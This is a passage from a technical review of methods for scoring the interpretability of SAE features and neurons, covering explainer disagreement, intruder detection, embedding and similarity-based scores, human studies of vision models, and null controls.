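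The claim that late layers are less interpretable therefore doesn't hold in general, because the trend depends on the kind of description. The clearest evidence is from Gemma 2 9B, where scores for the same SAE's features stayed flat with depth when the explainer described activating text, but rose when it described the features' effects. For GPT-2 XL, the evidence supports a narrower claim, that GPT-4 had more trouble describing late neurons by the text that activates them.

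## The same features given to different explainers

Researchers sometimes use scores to choose features for closer study, such as the ten clearest. If two explainers rank the features differently, that choice depends on the explainer. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this disagreement by changing one part of the instrument at a time and tracking each feature's score.

The experiments used SAE features from one layer each of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, with a target of about 250 active features per experiment. In the standard procedure, Google's Gemini Flash received the ten passages that activated a feature most strongly, wrote a description, and then scored it by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. One experiment added GPT-4o mini as a second explainer. Another used three paraphrases of each description. A third took the passages from four collections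 of text, ranging from general web pages to computer code. The last made five random draws of ten passages from a feature's top 100, with a new description for each draw.

### Agreement between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini

The team measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

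Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score when the explainer, or whatever else is under test, changes. By convention, 0.75 or more is good and anything below 0.5 is poor. Here is an example with invented scores:

| | Explainer 1 | Explainer 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
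| Feature B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Feature C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Each feature's two scores lie 0.1 above and below their mean, so the within-feature variance is 0.02. The three means have a variance of 0.09. Disagreement between explainers accounts for 0.01 of that (half of 0.02, because each mean averages two scores), and differences between features account for the other 0.08. The ICC is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.80.

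Now suppose the explainers disagree just as much, but the means are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The variance of the means falls to 0.01, which disagreement alone could produce, and the ICC is 0. If the means are even closer together, the estimate is negative. So a low ICC can mean that the explainers disagree a lot, or only that the features have similar means.

These are the published ICCs, with Pythia before Apertus:

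| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording only | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |
| Text collection | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Sample draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |

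The two explainers' scores agreed well on detection, less well on simulation and badly on fuzzing. Fuzzing scores for paraphrases of a single description agreed about as badly, so the fuzzing result probably has little to do with the explainers, and the metric can't show much about how they differ.

In simulation, the two explainers disagreed only a little more than two wordings of the same description did, by a rough calculation from the ICCs and the spread of scores. On Pythia, a single feature's score typically moved by about 0.12 whether the explainer or the wording changed. On Apertus, it moved by 0.16 for a new explainer and 0.12 for new wording. The ICC on Pythia was much lower for a new explainer (0.568) than for new wording (0.860), but scores in the explainer experiment also covered a narrower range, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 compared with 0.31, and a narrower range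 lowers the ICC even when individual scores move by the same amount. Some of the disagreement between explainers may also be luck, because each explainer described each feature only once.

### Which features come out on top

An ICC covers all the features at once, but people who select features care mostly about the top of the list. For this, van der Ben and colleagues compared the sets $A$ and $B$ of the $k$ highest-scoring features under two conditions. The Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, and the *lift* compares it with what random choice from $N$ features would give:

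$$J_k = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J_k}{k/(2N-k)}$$

On Pythia, the top-ten lists from Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini shared four features on simulation (a lift of 12.15), one on detection, three on fuzzing and six on purity. On Apertus, the corresponding counts were three, three, four and two. Two random lists would share fewer than one feature on average, so the explainers clearly agree more than chance would predict. But except for purity on Pythia, someone who studied the ten best features would study mostly different ones depending on the explainer.

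Detection had the best ICC of the four metrics on Pythia but the worst top-ten overlap. Ties may explain the low overlap. Detection used about 20 passages per feature, and its scores move in steps of 0.05 in the examples the paper prints. If dozens of features tie near the top, small chance differences determine which ten make the list.

### Five draws of passages

Agreement was much worse across sample draws than across explainers. Feature 2208 in Pythia responds to algebra, and Gemini Flash gave nearly the same description of it on all five draws, mentioning algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the descriptions barely changed, the paper concludes that the passages used for scoring cause the noise. It also warns that checking whether descriptions are similar will not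 reveal the problem.

There is something odd about these draws, though. Averaged over all features, simulation scores were:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The averages vary by about 0.6 between draws, in the same pattern for two unrelated subject models. Averaging over 150 or more features would cancel nearly all random variation that was independent for each feature, so something common to both runs must have raised or lowered most scores in a draw together, perhaps a setting in the program that picked the passages. Purity follows a similar pattern.

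A shift like this lowers the ICC without changing which features score best. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, removing the shift raises the simulation ICC only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. The top-ten lists, which a common shift can't affect, had lifts of 0.82 and 0.97, no better than chance. So the finding that simulation rankings don't replicate on a new draw still stands, but the size of the draw effect may partly be an artefact of this experiment.

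### Variance shares for the pipeline and the SAE

The team also divided the variance in scores among the things it had changed, including the design of the SAE, for which it compared three types. The shares are in percent, again with Pythia first:

| Metric | Text collection | Sample draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
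| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

SAE design accounts for at most 15%, and the pipeline accounts for the rest. A better score for a new kind of SAE is therefore weak evidence that the SAE is better if the score comes from one draw of passages and one text collection.

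The explainer's share of the variance, 5 to 11%, depends on how widely the researchers varied the explainers and everything else they tested. They used text collections as different as Wikipedia and computer code, but two explainers chosen for being similar. The explainer's share would probably have been larger if one explainer had been a far weaker model, so the low figure isn't proof that the choice of explainer hardly matters. The shares also add up to about 100% with nothing left for differences between features, so they don't measure how much of a score depends on the feature itself.

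Some of the text effect may also be real. One Pythia feature's description changed from products and services on web text to disclosures and directives on Wikipedia, and its simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. The feature may do something different in an encyclopedia. But rankings were also unstable between two general web collections, where that explanation is much less plausible.

van der Ben and colleagues describe Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini as small, efficient models of comparable ability, so their experiment tests *which* explainer a researcher uses and not how capable it is. Gemini Flash was also the scorer, and might have favoured its own descriptions. (One passage in the appendix has a different model doing the scoring, but the rest of the paper names Gemini Flash.) No such favouritism shows in the averages, since GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher on simulation for both subjects.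 And with one layer per subject, the study can't test whether layers keep their order.

Differences between large groups of features may survive a change of explainer better than top-ten lists do. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) had a scorer use each feature's description to rank three passages by how strongly they activate the feature. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the quarter of features that contributed most to total activation scored 61.8% on average, and the other features scored 64.1%. They then repeated the test on six of the SAEs with every pairing of two explainers and two scorers, and the difference remained on average.

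### Bad descriptions and bad features

When a feature scores badly under one explainer, the easiest way to find out why is to look at how it fails. Puri and colleagues designed their four metrics for this: purity, clarity, responsiveness and faithfulness.

For clarity, a language model writes new texts that fit the description, and a program checks whether they activate the feature more than random texts do. If $P$ is the probability that a text written to fit beats a random one, then

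$$\text{clarity} = |2P - 1|$$

which is 1 when the two kinds of text separate perfectly and 0 when they don't separate at all. Responsiveness uses the same formula on real passages, after a model has rated which ones contain the concept. Faithfulness measures whether amplifying the feature makes the subject model write about the concept more often.

One feature in their examples responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is only "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the real passages that activate the feature contain the word "belt". Clarity is low because when a model writes texts about belts, they are mostly about clothing and don't activate the feature. The feature is fine but needs a better description. Another feature has a description that fits its main concept, but its purity is low because it also responds strongly to other things. Puri and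 colleagues attribute this low purity to the feature itself.

The second diagnosis is less certain than the first. Under their definition, a feature that responds to several unrelated topics still counts as well described if the description lists them all. So low purity can also mean that the explainer stopped at the first topic it found.

The metrics also show why better units can need better explainers. In Gemma 2 2B, SAE features had higher purity than neurons (0.69 compared with 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 compared with 0.67). Increasing the number of SAE features from about 16,000 to 65,000 lowered clarity further, to 0.46. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs split concepts more finely, so the explainer has to describe them more exactly.

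### From a 1-billion-parameter explainer to GPT-4o

Puri and colleagues also varied the explainer's capability, which the comparison of Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini did not. They ran six explainers at a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, with GPT-4o mini doing the ratings throughout:

| Metric | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
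| Clarity | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Purity | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Faithfulness | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Purity more than doubles from the weakest explainer to the strongest, but most of the gain comes between the 1-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter models, and the smaller of these often failed to answer in the required format. From the 3-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o, clarity and purity rise by about 0.1. Faithfulness hardly changes over that range, perhaps because these explainers received the text that activates a feature but no information about the feature's effects.

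Compared with the pair of similar explainers, this table is stronger evidence that a bad enough explainer can make features look uninterpretable. It also suggests diminishing returns from better explainers, but the strongest explainer dates from 2024, and the rater, a smaller model from the same family, may have missed some of what a sharper description added. The table gives averages at one layer, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o helped all features a little or a few features a lot.

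### Three explanations that disagree

Another approach is to collect several explanations of each feature and have people judge the evidence. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for all 16,384 SAE features at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each described every feature. Each description received a fuzzing score, a detection score and an *embedding* score, which measures whether the description is closer in meaning to passages that activate the feature than to other passages.

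To measure consensus, a program splits the descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, shared equally among its phrases. With $n_g$ for the number of explainers in group $g$ and $W_g$ for the total weight of its phrases, the consensus is

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_g \frac{n_g - 1}{2}\, W_g$$

A phrase that only one explainer wrote adds nothing to the consensus. If three explainers each write two phrases, one that all three share and one that no other explainer wrote, the consensus is 0.5.

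Three interpretability researchers then sorted the features using this evidence and 20 activating passages per feature. If the passages had a visible pattern that the descriptions left out, they attributed the problem to the explainers. If there was no visible pattern and the explainers disagreed, they labeled the feature noisy. Disagreement between metrics, such as high detection with low fuzzing, could also help, but in practice the scores had little influence. One researcher ignored them, another said they hardly mattered, and the third checked them but never changed a judgment because of them.

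| | Well explained | Explainers missed a pattern | Noisy feature | One concept split arbitrarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 8,403 | 801 | 7,123 | 57 |
| Researcher 2 | 7,567 | 1,430 | 7,369 | 18 |
| Researcher 3 | 7,319 | 1,410 | 7,613 | 42 |

All three attributed most failures to the features. If they are right, better explainers would fix at most about a sixth of the failures, and fixing the rest would require a better SAE.

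But each researcher gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier trained on those judgments labelled the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the labels against a reference set that one of them compiled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Averaged over the categories, F1 was 0.60 to 0.65 for the hand labels and only 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The hand labels support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Leaving aside the split concepts, the researchers judged 16 of 21, 20 of 29 and 25 of 31 failures to be noisy features. These samples weren't random, because the system favoured ambiguous cases.

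A person who looks for a pattern is also an explainer and can miss one. Judgments at the last stage took about a minute each. For one feature, the explainers agreed on the description "missing", but a researcher rejected it after finding few matches in the passages. On a second look, the researcher noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and decided the explainers had been right. Some features in the noisy column may therefore have patterns that no one spotted in a minute.

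The explainers' disagreements are also hard to interpret. Llama received passages from across the feature's full range of activation, while the other two explainers' descriptions came from Neuronpedia and were based on different inputs. Llama also did the scoring for fuzzing and detection.

### An explainer that works in several steps

An explainer can also improve by revising its work. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for neurons that respond to several things. GPT-4o first writes a broad description, then splits it into separate conditions, such as "the symbol # in a Python comment". A program groups conditions with similar meanings and picks one description from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each chosen description for up to five rounds. In each round, it receives the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new candidates, and the program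 keeps the best.

The score is simulation, with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator. To isolate the effect of revision, Liu and colleagues compared the full procedure with one that stopped before the rewriting, on the same 200 neurons in each layer:

| Subject and layers | First layer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (5, 10, 20, 31) | 0.453 → 0.508 | 0.334 → 0.390 | 0.464 → 0.516 | 0.364 → 0.411 |
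| Gemma 2 2B (5, 9, 18, 25) | 0.600 → 0.663 | 0.539 → 0.620 | 0.517 → 0.619 | 0.452 → 0.550 |
| Qwen3 4B (5, 9, 18, 25) | 0.489 → 0.589 | 0.469 → 0.567 | 0.461 → 0.562 | 0.475 → 0.574 |

Scores rose by 0.05 to 0.10 everywhere. The neurons and the simulator stayed the same, so the gain must come from the descriptions. But some of it may be due to more attempts rather than learning from feedback, because the program could choose among as many as 40 candidates and chose by the same kind of score that the paper reports. Choi and colleagues got large gains on Llama's neurons just by sampling 25 descriptions and keeping the best. The best of 40 independent descriptions per group would have been a fairer baseline.

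The splitting step can also produce descriptions that aren't distinct. For a neuron that Choi and colleagues' method described as responding to certain American university towns, the new procedure gave three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any town. The third includes the other two, so these may be three guesses about the same pattern.

The table gives scores for four layers under two procedures, so it also bears on the claim about depth. In all three models, the layers rank in the same order before and after revision. In Llama, the lowest score is at layer 10, close to the dip that Choi and colleagues found at layer 11. In Gemma, scores fall steadily with depth, and revision narrows the gap between the first and last tested layers from 0.148 to 0.113. Revision removed 16% of the shortfall from a perfect score at layer 5 and 18% at layer 25. Removing 16%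 at both layers would have narrowed the gap by about 0.023, so roughly two thirds of the narrowing could come from the early layer having less room to improve.

However, Puri and colleagues found a different curve for neurons in the same Gemma model. Their clarity scores were 0.60 at layer 3, 0.44 at layer 12, 0.67 at layer 20 and 0.59 at layer 25, and their purity scores followed the same pattern. They inspected 50 features from layer 12 by hand and found that these responded to many unrelated things. They had tuned their prompt on layer 20, which may have raised that layer's scores. They also picked neurons at random, while Liu and colleagues took the 200 in each layer that were active most often, and the two teams used different metrics. Any of these choices could have changed the curve, even if both teams had used the same explainer.

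## Scoring features without a written explanation

When a score depends on a written description, a feature can score badly just because the explainer described it badly. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) leave out the description. They show an evaluator, either a person or a model, several passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and test whether the evaluator can spot the one that doesn't.

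### Four passages and an intruder

In *intruder detection*, the evaluator receives five numbered passages, each 32 tokens long, and has to give the number of the intruder, the one passage that doesn't activate the feature. The other four passages have their active tokens highlighted. The intruder activates other features, and a program highlights about as many of its tokens, chosen at random. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

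For the feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", four passages would have "stop" highlighted and the intruder might have "harbour" highlighted. The evaluator can answer correctly without stating the rule. The four activating passages in each trial come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones.

Paulo and Belrose tried this on 56 SAE features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model, and did the human trials themselves. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Paulo and Belrose mostly scored higher than Claude, which they consider good news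 because it suggests Claude isn't finding convoluted patterns that people can't see.

They also gave the same features to four other models. These are the Pearson correlations between evaluators:

| | Human | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | QwQ 32B | Gemini Flash 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.58 | | | |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.63 | | |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 | |
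| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Apart from the small Llama, the models agree with one another (0.85 to 0.91) more than with people (0.77 to 0.84). The models may share blind spots, but the gap could also come from noise in the human scores, which rest on only 10 to 20 trials per feature, compared with 100 for the models. The standard error of a human score is about 12 percentage points at 65% accuracy. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's.

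This crossed comparison of evaluators and features shows good agreement among capable evaluators. It can't show whether layers keep the same order across evaluators, because there were only about 14 features per layer and the published scores pool the layers.

### When the evaluator is too weak

Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, barely above chance. Suppose an evaluator sees the pattern in a share $g$ of trials and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is then

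$$A = g + \frac{1-g}{5}$$

By this formula, people saw the pattern in 56% of trials and the small Llama in 9%, or about a sixth as often. If that ratio held for every feature, one on which people score 90% would get 31% from Llama, and one on which they score 40% would get 23%. A difference of 50 points shrinks to 8. Even with 100 trials per feature, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so the clear feature and the murky one would be hard to tell apart. Someone who used only this evaluator would conclude that almost nothing in SmolLM2 is interpretable. (Its scores weren't pure noise, since they still had a correlation of 0.64 with people's.)

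Limiting the answer's length can have the same effect. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied intruder detection to a model that predicts the structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. As a control, they used 20 features that each respond to one kind of amino acid, about as simple as a feature can be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17% when answers were limited to 16 tokens and 97% when the limit was 512. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86% under the shorter limit, mainly because it usually replied with just a number, the format their program expected. They added the control only because early scores were suspiciously flat. Without it, they write, chance-level accuracy "would have looked identical to genuine uninterpretability".

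### Measuring similarity between passages

Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper method, *embedding scoring*, which doesn't ask the evaluator a question at all. A network of 22 million parameters converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Take a set $E^+$ of activating passages, a set $E^-$ of non-activating ones, and a new passage $q$. A program calculates how much closer $q$ is to the first set than to the second:

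$$d(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e \in E^+} \cos(q, e) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e \in E^-} \cos(q, e)$$

Here $n$ is the number of passages in each set, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. If the feature has a consistent meaning, $d$ should be higher for new passages that activate it than for ones that don't. An AUC measures how well $d$ separates the two groups.

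The correlation with human intruder scores was 0.48, compared with 0.84 for intruder detection by a language model. Fuzzing, which uses a written description, reached 0.69. So leaving out the description doesn't bring a score closer to human judgment if the remaining evaluator is poor.

Paulo and Belrose blame the embedding network, which represents the whole passage and probably doesn't take the highlighting into account. Passages that activate the "stop" feature could be about traffic, cooking or a quarrel, and share only a couple of words. Consistent with this explanation, embedding scores correlated more strongly with detection scores (0.58), for which the scorer reads passages without highlighting, than with fuzzing scores (0.46).

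### People as a fixed instrument

Embedding scoring borrows from a task that vision researchers had designed for people. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task to compare nine image models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Explainers based on language models improve every few months, which complicates comparing old subject models with new ones. Human judgments are more consistent, because people recruited in the same way, with the same instructions and attention checks, perform about the same whichever model they are judging.

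In the *two-alternative task*, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit most strongly and nine that activate it least. Two new images appear between these sets, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly, and the participant has to choose the first kind. Guessing succeeds half the time. About 30 people judged each unit. The team collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed every quality check.

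The models ranged from GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old and has 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million. Their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images. Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, most differences between models weren't significant, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. OpenAI had found that explanation scores fell steeply as language models got larger. That drop could have occurred because the explainer was worse at describing larger models, but bad descriptions can't account for the flat result for vision models, because the study used no written descriptions.

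Scores depend on which images participants see, and the effect of the images varies by model. In another condition, participants saw synthetic images, which a program optimizes to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Every model scored lower than it had with natural images, and scores tended to fall as the models' classification accuracy rose, a trend absent with natural images. Zimmermann and colleagues accept that a better way of presenting units could reveal interpretability that their methods missed.

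The 80% also covers only the extremes of a unit's behavior. For two of the models, the team replaced the new images with less extreme ones, first from the 99th percentile of activation and then from lower percentiles. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to interpret at the extremes weren't reliably easy to interpret with the less extreme images. Paulo and Belrose found a smaller drop in text, where accuracy was up to 20 points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest.

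A layer's depth hardly predicted its score in seven of the nine models, but in the two trained on the largest dataset, later layers were clearly more interpretable.

### Replacing people with a similarity measure

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a network trained to judge the similarity of images as people do. The calculation uses the same $d$ as embedding scoring, with images instead of passages. For a strongly activating image $q^+$ and a weakly activating one $q^-$, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

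$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{d(q^+) - d(q^-)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The team chose the constant $\tau$, 0.16, so that the results roughly matched the range of human scores on 5% of the units. (The paper prints 0.16 as a multiplier, but cosine similarities are too small for that to give the high scores it reports, so the program presumably divides.) As an invented example, let the strong image have an average similarity of 0.60 to the activating set and 0.30 to the other, and the weak image 0.35 and 0.40. Then $d$ is 0.30 for the strong image and −0.05 for the weak one, and $p$ is 0.90. The average of $p$ over 20 such tasks is the unit's *Machine Interpretability Score*.

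The scores correlated with the human results at 0.98 for whole models and 0.80 for single units. Noise in the human data would have limited even a perfect predictor of single units to about 0.82. The team then picked the 42 units the measure rated easiest and the 42 it rated hardest in each of two models. People had not judged any of these units before. New participants did best on the units rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest.

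Without needing human judges, Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Better classifiers tended to score lower, with a moderate correlation of about −0.5, whereas the earlier, smaller sample had shown no gain.

It also showed a clearer relationship between score and depth. Scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily, and dropped again in the last tenth. The early dip and recovery resemble the curve that Choi and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, although the subject models and methods have almost nothing in common. The human data may have been too sparse to show such a curve, because it covered fewer than a hundred units per model, spread over many layers.

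The team also tested how much the choice of similarity measure matters, by replacing DreamSim with two older measures, LPIPS and DISTS. These are the correlations with people's scores:

| Similarity measure | Single units | Whole models |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

All three reproduce the human comparison of models almost perfectly, but LPIPS is unreliable for individual units. Errors on single units largely cancel out when averaged over dozens of them. This may be why, with language models, lists of the ten best features change so much between explainers while differences between large groups of features persist. But averaging doesn't remove errors that consistently favor one group of units over another, and the swap covered models and single units but not layers. DreamSim might simply be better at judging the kinds of image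 that activate late units.

Other researchers have built similar measures. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a feature by how similar its most activating images are, and checks the scores against 71 people's answers to 1,000 questions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also compares embedding-based measures with human judgments. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies the Machine Interpretability Score to language models such as GPT-2 small, and to neurons recorded in a biological visual cortex. It gives the language models single words as inputs, so the scores leave out everything a neuron does with context.

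### Choosing by elimination

Human accuracy is a less neutral measure than the 2023 study assumed. Its participants also saw the images that activate a unit least, so they could reject the new image that resembled those without knowing what the unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the nine most activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. If participants had no such shortcut, accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

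The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting each model's own baseline leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But the reversal depends on the scale. ResNet-50's gain is 57.5% of the 40 points available above its baseline, and ViT-B/32's is 56.9% of the 46.4 available, which makes the two about level. On either measure, ResNet-50 no longer has a clear lead, which weakens the case for comparing raw human scores between models. The automated score has the same weakness, because $d$ also counts resemblance to the least activating images.

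Colin and colleagues then designed two tests without a wrong option to eliminate. In one, participants see images that activate an SAE feature and click on the place in a new image where they think it is active. Chance is 50 on the scale for this test. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. A program then measures how well the descriptions fit the images, where chance is 0.19, and how well different people's descriptions agree. The analysis covers 377 participants and the last layers of six vision transformers:

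| Model | Pointing | Fit to images | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, which learn from broader data than labelled categories. All four scored below the supervised ViT-B, which is about the same size. This agrees with the 2023 finding that more training data brings no gain. The evidence on size alone is mixed, since the supervised ViT-B beat the smaller ViT-S by 5.7 points at pointing but did not beat it on how well descriptions fit.

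### Recognizing a pattern and stating it

Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can intuitively understand its meaning and so tell activating examples from others, even without a good description. People can likewise recognize a friend's handwriting without being able to say what is distinctive about it. If a feature is recognizable but hard to describe, its low description score reflects the limits of short sentences. People reached 65% accuracy from examples alone, which suggests that examples can be enough.

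One objection is that the score still depends on the evaluator. In the formula for an explanation score as a sum, leaving out the description removes the explainer's effect and its interaction with features, but the evaluator's own effect and interaction with features remain. The study of the protein model shows how much this can matter. Over 5,640 trials on 141 features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 34.3% of the time. A simple rule that used only which amino acids were highlighted was right 36.3% of the time, and it also passed 16 of the 17 features that Claude passed. In 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid was the same as in the other passages, Claude did no better than guessing, so it seems to have recognized little besides amino acids.

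How a program builds the trials also matters. In Jedryszek and Crook's test, the genuine passages were centred on the activation, so their middle was always highlighted. They found that highlighting the intruder at random would have let a rule that sees only highlight positions reach 80%, and they avoided this by copying the positions from real examples. Paulo and Belrose highlight at random, so their test would have the same flaw if its passages were centred. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, counts their study among several that vary the explainer, the model or the settings, none of which measures how high a rule could score using only the way the items were built.

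Another objection is that an evaluator can pick out an intruder without understanding the feature. For the feature that responds to "under someone's belt", the evaluator would only need to notice the word "belt", because a random intruder is unlikely to contain it. A harder test would use intruders that contain "belt" in other phrases.

Unlike a feeling of recognition, a statement can also be checked against new cases. Jedryszek and Crook had Claude describe the 17 features that passed and turned each description into a prediction about a protein database. The database supported all 17 claims about amino acids, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about their surroundings. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study felt most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 ranked last on pointing and on agreement between descriptions.

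It is less clear how often people can point to a feature but not name it, or name it but not point to it. Across the six vision models, pointing had a correlation of 0.84 with how well descriptions fit the images and 0.82 with how well the descriptions agreed with each other. Colin and colleagues conclude that either test may be enough on its own. But six models is a small sample, and a correlation between averages can hide both kinds of exception, which the study gives examples of. The program that scored the fit was also a version of CLIP, one of the six models tested, although six alternative programs gave broadly similar results.

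In the protein study, description did better than recognition for one feature. The feature scored 42% on intruder detection, below the 50% needed to pass. But Claude described it as responding to amino acids that bind zinc, and this description matched known zinc-binding sites about six times as often as chance would predict. Claude had some help with the description, since the prompt included database notes on nearby parts of the protein.

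Running both tests on the same features would help locate a failure. If an evaluator finds the intruder easily but the feature's description scores badly, the feature has a pattern that the explainer didn't capture or that no short sentence can capture. If both scores are low, the feature may have no pattern, or the evaluator may have missed it. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses a design that could measure what is lost when a pattern is put into words. GPT-5.6 chooses which of two images activates a feature more, given either example images or a text description based on them. The evaluator and the features stay the same, so a difference in accuracy must come from the form of the explanation.

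## Tests where there should be little to explain: random networks, shuffled descriptions and counting rules

Leaving out the description shows how much a score depends on the explainer's wording. A *null control* instead removes what the score should measure and keeps the rest of the procedure. If the score barely falls, most of it came from something other than what it should measure.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotions, because it involved many statistical tests and no correction for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends doing the same with neural networks by running the whole analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism in question and checking whether it still produces an explanation.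 Correcting for the number of tests fixes the easy cases, but in the harder ones a result is far above chance and still no better than the result for a network with random weights.

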